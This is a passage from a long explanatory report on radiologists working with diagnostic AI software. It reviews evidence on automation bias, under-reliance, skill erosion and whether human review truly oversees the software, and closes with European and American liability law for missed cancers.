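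A second reader may still add something when software is in use. MASAI's comparison group was two radiologists without software. ScreenTrustCAD also tested two radiologists with software, and that combination found the most cancers. A health service that replaces the second reader with software gets results at least as good as before with less work, but it may find fewer cancers than if it had added the software and kept both readers.

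ScreenTrustCAD, where software alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists, comes closest to testing software without a human reader. The software could dismiss an image on its own, but, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, the women it flagged went to the consensus conference, where radiologists decided whom to recall.

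## When readers trust software too much or too little

Anyone who reads an image with the software's output on the screen has to decide whether to believe that output. This decision requires trust, which psychologists define as a willingness to depend on someone whose actions one cannot fully check when something is at stake. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, apply this definition to a pathologist who relies on a program's advice about a possible tumour.

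Wong and colleagues compare how much people trust a system with how much trust it deserves. People who trust it too much tend to overuse it and accept its mistakes, while those who trust it too little tend to neglect it and ignore good advice, as doctors do when they override medication warnings after too many needless ones. Reliance that matches the software's accuracy falls between the two. What people say about software may not reliably predict how they use it, so the most useful experiments measure what readers do with its output.

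### Choosing when to disagree

Suppose a program and a radiologist each judge the same 100 images as normal or abnormal. The program is right on 85 and the radiologist on 80. Both are right on 70, only the program is right on 15, only the radiologist on 10, and both are wrong on 5. They disagree on 25 images, so the value of combining them depends on how the radiologist settles those 25.

| How the radiologist settles disagreements | Images judged correctly |
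|---|---|
| Always keeps to the first judgement | 80 |
| Always accepts the program's answer | 85 |
| Tosses a coin | 82.5 |
| Picks the right side three times in four | 89 |
| Always picks the right side | 95 |

A radiologist who accepts all of the program's suggestions will do only as well as the program, and accepting none of them is the same as working without it. Moderate trust doesn't help if it is applied blindly, because a radiologist who sides with the program in a fixed share of disagreements, regardless of who is right, will on average score between 80 and 85. To beat the program, the radiologist has to pick the right side in more than 15 of the 25 disagreements (60 per cent).

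This gets harder as software improves. Suppose the program were right on 95 images and the radiologist could correct only 2 of its 5 errors. They would disagree on 19 images, and the radiologist would have to pick the right side in more than 17 of them. (The example counts all errors alike. If a missed cancer matters more than a false alarm, a radiologist who catches a few extra cancers may be worth having even at the cost of more errors overall.)

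### Accepting wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its failure to flag anything, even when the image contradicts it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested it with 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI system that did not exist. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to win the radiologists' confidence. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

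| Readers' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Implied score on the 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column applies the paper's published rates to 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions, a calculation that is not in the paper itself. A reader who copied every suggestion would have scored 70 per cent. The very experienced readers barely beat that, and the others fell short of it. The readers accepted most of the wrong suggestions but gave a different answer for about a fifth of the right ones, so they trusted the system too much and too little in the same session. Some of those different answers may have been in a neighbouring category, which would have made little difference to the patient.

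Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not test the radiologists without suggestions, so nobody knows how many of the 12 cases they would have rated correctly by themselves. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40 and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does so at work.

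A later experiment used a commercial product. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham gave ten readers 60 mammograms, first without software and six weeks later with it. The team had deliberately included many software errors. On the cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Their eyes moved slightly less (0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47), but a change that small seems unlikely to explain the whole loss. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it.

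On healthy cases that the software wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21 per cent without the software to 39 per cent with it, the opposite of what Dratsch and colleagues' results would suggest. The product showed a score out of 100 with each mark, and readers who saw a low score may have decided against a recall they would otherwise have made. In one normal case, where the highest score was 35, the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two. Everyone read without the software first, so practice could also have contributed to the improvement.

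Experience gave more protection in a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, in 20 cases. On cases where the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. With so few readers, the study is weak evidence that experience can remove automation bias altogether.

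Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same bad advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from software or from a human expert. Double reading may therefore have the same weakness as software advice wherever the second reader can see the first reader's decision, as at most English screening centres.

### Giving software too little weight

The main evidence of neglect comes from an experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), first circulated in 2023. The researchers asked 227 radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists saw the software's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers treated the pooled opinion of five specialists as the correct answer.

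By that standard, the software, a research program from 2019, was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions still did not improve their average performance, although seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 per cent. The radiologists' estimates moved 18 per cent closer to the software's. They did better when it gave a clear prediction that a condition was absent and worse when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. In a survey at the end, only 16 per cent of the radiologists called the software inaccurate.

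Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a formula for how a reader combines two opinions. It works with odds, so a probability of 60 per cent becomes 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. Written without logarithms, it is

odds after seeing the software = (reader's own odds)^d × (software's evidence)^b

An ideal reader would give a weight of 1 to both their own view (d) and the software's evidence (b). The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.88 for their own view and 0.26 for the software's evidence.

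The radiologists also made the mistake of acting as if the software's assessment were independent of their own. A radiologist and a program that examine the same X-ray respond to many of the same features, so their assessments overlap.

Suppose that 10 per cent of patients have a condition, and that a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 60 per cent while the software puts it at 30. Alone, the software's figure is evidence for the disease, because it raises the odds from 10 ÷ 90 to 30 ÷ 70, a factor of 3.9. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence and gives it full weight multiplies their own odds of 1.5 by 3.9, which gives a probability of 85 per cent. But the software's lower estimate is based on the same shadow, which is probably a reason to go below 60. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist ends up at 67 per cent, a smaller move in the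 wrong direction, so telling this radiologist to trust the software more would make the estimate worse.

In 22.5 per cent of the assessments, treating the software as independent pointed a radiologist to an adjustment in the wrong direction. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly shows mathematically that informative advice can make decisions worse when people misjudge how much it overlaps with what they already know.

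*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found neglect again in an experiment where the software gave a recommendation instead of a probability. Participants kept giving weight to their own first judgement although the software was often more accurate. Dratsch and colleagues' readers, who seem to be the opposite case, also departed from many correct suggestions. The format may explain part of the difference, because a reader can simply adopt a suggested category but has to combine a probability with their own judgement.

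### Which readers gain

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 radiologists from the same experiment, so its results are not independent evidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, the effect of the software's help ranged from raising a radiologist's average error by 1.3 points to lowering it by 1.4. That range is sizeable, since their errors without help ran from about 6 to 14 points.

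Years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which readers would gain from the software. Skill without the software did not predict it either, although people often assume that weaker readers benefit most. Yu and colleagues show how chance can produce that belief. A reader who does badly on some cases through bad luck will usually do better on a second attempt, with or without help. Weaker readers appeared to gain more when the researchers measured skill and benefit on the same cases, but the link was no longer significant when they used separate cases.

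The software's own errors mattered more, because readers gained less, or lost more, the further its prediction was from the truth. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy well gained more from the software. That fits the example of the 25 disagreements, because a reader can settle those well only by knowing when to doubt their own judgement.

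### Trust in a working hospital

Readers' trust in software may change over years, which experiments lasting hours can't capture. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system that introduced software to detect blood clots in the lungs. Across 117,063 scans, the radiologists agreed with 97 per cent of the software's negative results and 84 per cent of its alarms. They rejected 30 per cent of the alarms in the first year and 12 per cent by the second, after which the rate levelled off.

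The radiologists may have learned how good the alarms were, or they may have stopped checking them. The study doesn't show which, because it compares the software with the radiologists' reports and not with an independent record of who had a clot. The right rejection rate depends on how many alarms are false. In pooled tests, similar programs had a sensitivity of 88 per cent and a specificity of 86 per cent. If 15 in 100 patients had a clot (an invented figure), software that accurate would raise about 13 true alarms and 12 false ones, and radiologists who rejected only 12 per cent of all the alarms would be accepting most of the false ones. If the hospital's software was much more accurate, rejecting 12 per cent could be about right.

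Radiologists' habits still differed widely after five years, with some rejecting half of the alarms and others almost none. Those who moved the mouse over about a quarter of the alarms to look more closely agreed with 91 per cent of all alarms. Agreement was 81 per cent both among those who rarely did this and among those who did it often. A radiologist who disagrees with the software may therefore be ignoring it or checking it with unusual care.

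Repeat scans do little to show whether the radiologist or the software was right. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the software had not flagged and the patient had another scan within 30 days, neither the radiologist nor the software found a clot in 54 per cent of the repeat scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or the clot may have disappeared before the second scan.

### Comparison with the better partner

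*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, software alone and the two together, on tasks that ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

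When people were more accurate than the software, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the software was more accurate, adding a person worsened its results by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this difference with two tasks from a single study.

| Correct answers | Software alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

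They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when the software is wrong.

Results varied very widely between the experiments behind this average, many of which used paid online volunteers instead of experts. Choosing the better partner after the results are in also credits it with any good luck it had. But more recent evidence on radiologists is no more encouraging. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026), a meta-analysis of studies of layered mammography, found no significant improvement when either junior or senior radiologists had software assistance.

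Some large trials show clear gains with software, including the MASAI screening trial. Sánchez describes another, with 685 patients, in which software analysed the video during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The software raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. Both trials compared people with and without software, so they do not contradict Vaccaro and colleagues, who also found that software helps people.

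Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that assistance works when people can check it easily. A doctor can quickly look again at a marked spot on the bowel wall, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

### Proposed remedies

Dratsch suggests displaying the probability of each output, according to the Radiological Society of North America. But Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists saw probabilities and still combined them badly with their own judgement, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from confidence displays across their experiments. Kneusel and Mozer's graded colours helped novices, but mainly by showing them where to look. Because the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did worse when the software was unsure, a hospital might do better to hide uncertain predictions than to label them.

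Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, reviewed ten studies of how explaining a program's output affects clinicians' trust. Explanations raised trust in five studies, had no significant effect in three and could raise or lower it in two. More trust helps only if the advice is right. In one of the studies, on chemotherapy prescriptions, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept recommendations but did not help them identify the wrong ones. In another, marks on chest X-rays that explained the advice improved the diagnoses of doctors without specialist training in radiology, but not those of radiologists. Sánchez points out that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, so they may not reflect how the program reached it.

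A reader who forms an opinion before seeing the software's output can weigh the two against each other. Dentists seem to work this way by choice. In a 2024 study by Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues, *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, dentists looking for tooth decay in X-rays could switch the software on and off. They typically switched it on 44 per cent of the way through and used it for about a quarter of the time. The study did not measure whether this made them more accurate.

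Reading the images first does not seem to cure neglect of the software's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues' estimates of this neglect come partly from 35 radiologists who had diagnosed every case without the software before they saw its predictions. Readers who go first can also still be falsely reassured. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists rated mammograms, saw the software's output and then reconsidered. Those who changed a rating had various reasons, including a finding they had overlooked, while those who changed only their confidence mostly said they trusted the software more than their own first judgement.

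**Training and incentives.** Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received language-model advice containing deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received advice without them, so the course had not made them immune. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. Simple warnings may not be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) cites an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even though they knew the system was unreliable. Agarwal and colleagues offered some of their radiologists a bonus for accuracy, but it did not significantly change the software's effect.

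People can hardly learn when to trust a program if nobody tells them whether it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. The typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answers.

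| Combination compared with the better partner (g) | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Studies with explanations | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Explanations seem to do harm when people get no feedback on whether the explained answer was right, and they may help when people do get it. But only one of the four estimates, the negative one for explanations without feedback, is clearly different from zero. None of the studies varied feedback within one experiment, so those that provided it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

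Even if feedback works, radiologists and satellite analysts get it mostly about the software's alarms. They learn late or never about targets that both they and the software missed, so it is much harder for them to learn how far to trust the software when it flags nothing than when it raises an alarm.

If people are this bad at combining their own view with the software's, a programme can stop asking them to. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether the software, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who sees the software's prediction should decide each case. When they treated a missed diagnosis as very harmful, radiologists took part in 51 per cent of cases for one common finding, mostly without seeing the prediction. The researchers conclude that radiologists and the software should mostly handle separate cases instead of working on the same ones together.

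The gains may be modest. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) used data from 159 of these radiologists and chose among the same three options case by case. When human time cost nothing, this raised the diagnostic score by 0.025, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with using the best single option for every case. As human time became more expensive, the software eventually decided every case. Only three of Vaccaro and colleagues' 106 experiments gave people and software separate parts of the task, and the average gain in those three, 0.22, could be due to chance.

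Sun and colleagues' deferral rule performed best when the radiologist also saw the software's output, but averaging several radiologists' readings to represent one reader may have cancelled out some of their individual errors.

### Whether routine use erodes skill

A reader who relies on software every day may get worse at working without it. Sánchez's search found only one study that tested this directly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using detection software routinely. They counted only examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without the software. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the change (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after it (145 of 648). The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it remained after the researchers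 adjusted for other differences.

The decline may not be a loss of skill. The study was not randomised, so the patients examined without software may have differed between the two periods, and seasonal changes or a longer trend could have contributed. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose an ability. They may have become less vigilant when the software was off, which a reminder might fix. Nobody has shown that the decline lasts, or that it happens to radiologists or satellite analysts.

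If the software were always on, its benefit could outweigh a decline of this size, because the gain in the randomised trial was more than twice as large. The decline would matter most when the software failed or missed something, because readers would then have to find the abnormality or object themselves. A programme that keeps people as a safeguard therefore has reason to test them occasionally without the software, as Sánchez proposes.

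### When a human check protects anyone

A human check is a safeguard only if the reader can tell when the software is wrong and then overrules it. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, acknowledges that automation bias can weaken readers' ability to oversee the software. Defenders of the human reader therefore need evidence that readers prevent more harm by overruling the software correctly than they cause by overruling it mistakenly, not just that a radiologist approves every report.

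Evidence that software often misleads readers does not establish that it would do better without them. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced readers still gave the right rating in nearly half of the cases where the software's suggestion was wrong. A program working alone would have corrected none of those errors.

Few programmes collect the figures that would show whether readers trust software too much or too little. Sánchez proposes monitoring how often readers overrule the software, but the lung-clot study shows that the same rate can come from neglect or from careful checking. A hospital could learn more by adding cases with known outcomes to the normal workload, as Evans and colleagues did with their 50 cancers. Some cases would need a wrong software result, and others a correct one that is hard to believe. The second group is needed because a reader who overrules everything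 would catch every error in the first.

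## Who is responsible for a missed or false finding

Many people think a radiologist who rarely corrects the software is still worth keeping, because an injured patient then has somebody to question. But being responsible for a mistake can mean taking the blame for it, paying for it if a court orders it, or explaining it to the patient. When software is involved, these may not all fall to the same person.

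### One missed cancer, three arrangements

Suppose a mammogram shows a small tumour, but the woman is told that all is well, and doctors diagnose an interval cancer 18 months later. Usually nobody is at fault, but suppose this was one of the few interval cancers that most readers would have caught.

| What each may have to answer for | Software advises | Software sorts | Software reports alone |
|---|---|---|---|
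| Reader | Dismissing a mark, or missing an unmarked tumour | Missing a tumour as the only reader | Nothing, since nobody read the image |
| Hospital or screening programme | Choice of product, time allowed per case | The decision to use one reader for low scores | The decision to use no reader for clear cases |
| Manufacturer | Wrong or absent marks | A score that was too low | A false all-clear |
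| Regulator or certifier | Approving the product as an aid | Approving the scores for sorting | Approving results that no person checks |

When the software only advises, the radiologist is the obvious person to blame. If the software marked the tumour and the radiologist dismissed the mark, the manufacturer can say that the product worked. If the software missed the tumour, the manufacturer can still say that the radiologist was supposed to search the whole image.

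Triage makes responsibility harder to assign. Because the woman's score was low, only one radiologist read her images, and a second might have seen the tumour. The screening programme, not the radiologist, decided to use a single reader, relying on evidence about how well the scores work. If the policy finds more cancers overall, as software-supported reading did in the MASAI trial, it is hard to call the policy negligent, even though this woman might have been better off without it.

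In autonomous triage, no person reads the images that the software clears, so there is no reader to blame for a missed finding. The German company Vara has European clearance for such a product, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The screening programme can explain why it trusted the software, and the manufacturer can produce the score, but no reader can describe what they saw in the image.

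Responsibility for false alarms is simpler because, even under autonomous triage, a radiologist reads every examination that the software does not clear, so a person is involved before a healthy woman has further tests. Lawsuits also mostly concern misses. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* cites a British review in which most claims against radiologists alleged a missed or delayed tumour diagnosis.

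The law does not treat every miss as negligence, but this is hard to explain in court. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who points out that once somebody has shown jurors a tumour on an X-ray, even they can see it, and they struggle to believe that a trained specialist could reasonably have missed it. Software may make this hindsight bias worse. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals permanently store the software's findings with the images, so a patient's lawyer may be able to show the jury a mark that the radiologist dismissed.

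### The argument for a signature

The argument for having a person sign each report is based on accountability. A woman and her doctors will act on a report that she is healthy, so whoever makes that judgement should be able to give reasons for it, answer questions about it and face consequences for carelessness. Software can generate an explanation, but it can't lose its licence or pay damages. On this view, a person must therefore make the judgement, or at least adopt it as their own.

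The philosopher Joshua Hatherley holds that people will keep trusting medicine only if a clinician has final responsibility for a diagnosis, according to Muyskens, Ma and colleagues (2024) in *When can we Kick (Some) Humans “Out of the Loop”?*. Muyskens and colleagues disagree with how far others take this argument.

The argument for a signature shows that some person must answer for the result, but not that this person must have looked at the image. The head of a screening programme could answer for a policy of letting software clear some women, much as a hospital answers for its other equipment. The patient would lose an account of her own case, but that loss may be smaller than it seems, because a radiologist who spent 36 seconds on a mammogram two years ago is unlikely to remember it.

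Muyskens and colleagues use lumbar spinal stenosis, a narrowing of spaces in the lower spine that often causes back pain, to make the case for removing a human reader. A program developed in Singapore measures the narrowing on MRI scans about as well as specialist radiologists. One of the paper's five authors helped develop the program. With a radiologist checking the output, it cut reporting time from about 10 minutes to 3, which would save about 7,800 hours a year in Singapore.

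Muyskens and colleagues would allow a program that measures the spine on scans to work without a radiologist if it is at least as accurate as an expert, if an error carries little risk for the patient, and if patients gain a lot from the speed, accuracy or lower cost. They also require that the task's value not depend on a human doing it, and spine measurement easily meets that condition. Patients still see a clinician before and after the scan, and the surgeon looks at the scan, decides whether to operate and remains responsible for the patient's care. Muyskens and colleagues add that in places with few radiologists, a scan may go unread if software doesn't read it.

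This argument applies less well to breast screening. The back-pain patient has a surgeon who can notice that the measurements don't match the symptoms, but a woman whose mammogram is cleared has no symptoms and no further appointment until the next screening. A woman who is recalled has further tests, which would expose a false alarm. By the paper's reasoning, software could more safely recall women than clear them without human review. Companies automate clearing because it makes up nearly all the work.

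The argument then depends on what counts as low risk. A missed cancer can kill, but any one woman whom the software clears is very unlikely to have cancer. In the German PRAIM study, radiologists using the software found cancer in about one in 7,700 of the examinations that it had labelled normal. Muyskens and colleagues point out that stenosis is not life-threatening, which suggests that they care about how bad an error could be as well as how often it happens. On that view, breast screening would need a stronger case than theirs.

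They also doubt that patients care much about having a human reader, since patients rarely meet their radiologist and may value accuracy and speed more. This is plausible, but they give no figures on what patients want for their own scans, and they note that attitudes to such technology vary between cultures and generations. Surveys could also test Hatherley's worry about trust, which is a prediction about how people would react. A useful survey would describe the trade-off, for example by asking women whether they would accept a result no person had checked if it came sooner or the programme missed fewer cancers.

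### Reviewers who only take the blame

The person who signs off on a result may have had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the reputation of the system and of the people who designed and ran it.

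One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for part of the cooling system, so the operators judged the water level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and had told workers to cut corners on valve tests to save money. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that they got far more of the blame than their share of control justified.

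A radiologist who searches the whole mammogram is better placed than those operators. The radiologist sees the same image as the software and can recall any woman. Someone who spends a few seconds confirming an all-clear is more like the operators, and a satellite analyst who may check only the places the software has listed is most like them. That analyst can take responsibility for falsely reporting a missile site, but not for missing one on land the software had already cleared.

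In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to the green labels that companies put on polluting products, because it suggests safety without specifying what the person does, what they can see or whether they change any results. They cite the researcher Ben Green, who argues that rules requiring human oversight let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then avoid responsibility for the harm.

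The law can encourage hospitals to add a reviewer who has nothing useful to do. Wilson and colleagues point out that some protections in the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Adding such a reviewer might therefore leave patients with fewer rights than if the hospital had openly let the software decide.

*Humanwashing* is an argument about language and doesn't measure how common empty oversight is. But it proposes a practical check: ask what difference the person makes and what evidence there is for it. PRAIM's count of cancers among the examinations labelled normal gives a partial answer, and few hospitals could provide similar evidence about their own readers.

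### What a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) list four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions, and want to prevent harm. They argue that the first three also make a person morally responsible.

If they are right, a hospital can't count on a reader to protect patients from a mistake that the reader lacks the power or knowledge to prevent, and it shouldn't blame the reader for that mistake.

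Sterz and colleagues warn against options that don't work in practice, such as a broken stop button. A radiologist can nearly always overrule the software and recall a woman, but that power shrinks if managers treat every disagreement as a delay or demand a written justification for it. Under the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, the radiologist doesn't have to give one.

The person reviewing an image needs to see all of it and to know roughly how often the software is wrong on similar images. An overall accuracy figure does not show this.

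The person reading the images must be able to recognise the software's mistakes, and the inexperienced radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues seldom did. Asking such a reader to supervise the software makes them responsible for errors they mostly can't see.

Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander. Checking scans the software has cleared could be just as dull. At the rate found in PRAIM, someone who read only those scans, for the English minimum of 5,000 women a year, would find a cancer about once every 18 months.

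*Don't blame me* (2026) tested how responsible people feel when a system they oversee fails, in this case in a drone crash. People who had no meaningful choice felt that they had known less and contributed less to the crash than people who had one. The experiment measured only feelings, and a court could judge responsibility differently. But a hospital that relies on a sense of responsibility to keep the people who read its scans careful should worry if their job gives them no meaningful choice.

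### European law in December 2026

Three sets of European rules are relevant to the missed cancer. Two govern what a company may sell, and the third helps an injured person claim compensation from the company.

The EU's medical device rules already require an independent organisation, called a notified body, to assess most diagnostic software before a company can sell it. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, automatically classes any such software as high-risk, as the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains. Manufacturers will have to satisfy both laws.

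But the AI Act's duties for high-risk medical devices do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law signed in July, postponed them by a year to 2 August 2028 because the technical standards and the national bodies that check compliance were not ready. It also lets the European Commission limit these duties where the device rules already impose equivalent ones. Products already in use on 2 August 2028 are exempt unless their makers later change the design significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission has separately proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical software, so the duties may change again before they apply.

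Article 14 of the AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak protection, because clinicians may follow advice from a system they know to be unreliable.

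Article 14 requires human oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and setting. It does not explicitly require a person to examine every image, so it seems to allow a human on the loop, who watches overall results and can switch the software off. Vara presents its monitoring system as oversight of this kind. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features: at least two competent people must usually confirm each match before anyone acts on it. The lawmakers could have required case-by-case checks for medical images too, but did not. No court has yet ruled on what Article 14 requires of a screening programme, and national guidelines can be stricter.

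The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), is likely to matter more to the injured woman. It covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product. She would not have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but she would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect harmed her.

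The directive makes her case easier to prove. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the software was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes either one excessively difficult to prove and she has shown that it is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

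The manufacturer remains fully liable to the patient even if someone else also made a mistake. If defective software failed to mark the tumour and a careless radiologist then missed it, the patient can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which may try to recover part of it from others under national law. The manufacturer cannot avoid this liability by contract. A hospital that develops software for its own use counts as a manufacturer.

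A missed cancer doesn't by itself prove that the software is defective. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and nobody can expect a screening program to find every tumour. Courts must consider the product's instructions and foreseeable use, among other things. A manufacturer whose instructions tell a radiologist to search the whole image may therefore have a better defence than one that sells software to give the all-clear with no human check. The patient's lawyer could reply that radiologists foreseeably search less carefully when the software marks nothing.

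The directive thus weakens, but doesn't remove, one reason for keeping a human reader, that a patient would otherwise have nobody to sue. If software of normal quality, used as intended, misses a woman's cancer, she may have no claim against the manufacturer, though she might have had none against a careful radiologist either.

Each country's own law still governs claims against radiologists and hospitals. An EU proposal on liability for AI would have covered some of these claims, but Wilson and colleagues note that the EU has withdrawn it.

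### American law and two mock trials

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell medical software for a stated use. It clears most such products as substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and has a separate route, De Novo, for new kinds of device. It does not always require a human reader. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result that no clinician interprets. The Next Web calls it the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine.

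Clearance does not settle whether a radiologist was negligent. In both the United States and Germany, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused the injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). The test is whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful doctor would have. In the United States, a jury of ordinary people usually decides this after hearing experts hired by each side. German judges rely heavily on an independent medical expert appointed by the court.

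Jurors decide many American cases, so their view of software matters. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment on this that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in invented lawsuits against radiologists. In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about the software.

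| What the jurors learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about any software | Just over 56% |
| The software also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The software also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The software found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. The share of jurors who sided against the radiologist was nearly 20 percentage points higher when the software had correctly raised an alarm than when there was no software. When the software made the same mistake as the radiologist, the share fell only from 56 to 50 per cent, and with five groups that difference could be chance.

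Telling jurors about the software's errors made them more lenient. Bernstein thinks this is because people otherwise assume that AI gets everything right. Which error rate jurors hear may matter too. The third group heard the false omission rate, the share of the software's negative results that are wrong. This rate is low when disease is rare. The double readers in MASAI missed about one cancer in four. Yet for every 10,000 women screened, only 18 of their 9,801 clear results, or one in 545, were wrong. A juror who hears "one in 545" may be more likely to conclude that trusting a negative result was sensible than one who hears "one in four".

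Judgments of liability also depend on whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the software's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 follow-up with 282 people, in which a radiologist wrongly overruled software that had correctly flagged a brain scan. Nearly 75 per cent of participants found a failure in the duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the software flagged it. This fell to 53 per cent when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the software's result. In the earlier study, the figure was 56 per cent when no software was used, although the two experiments may not be directly comparable.

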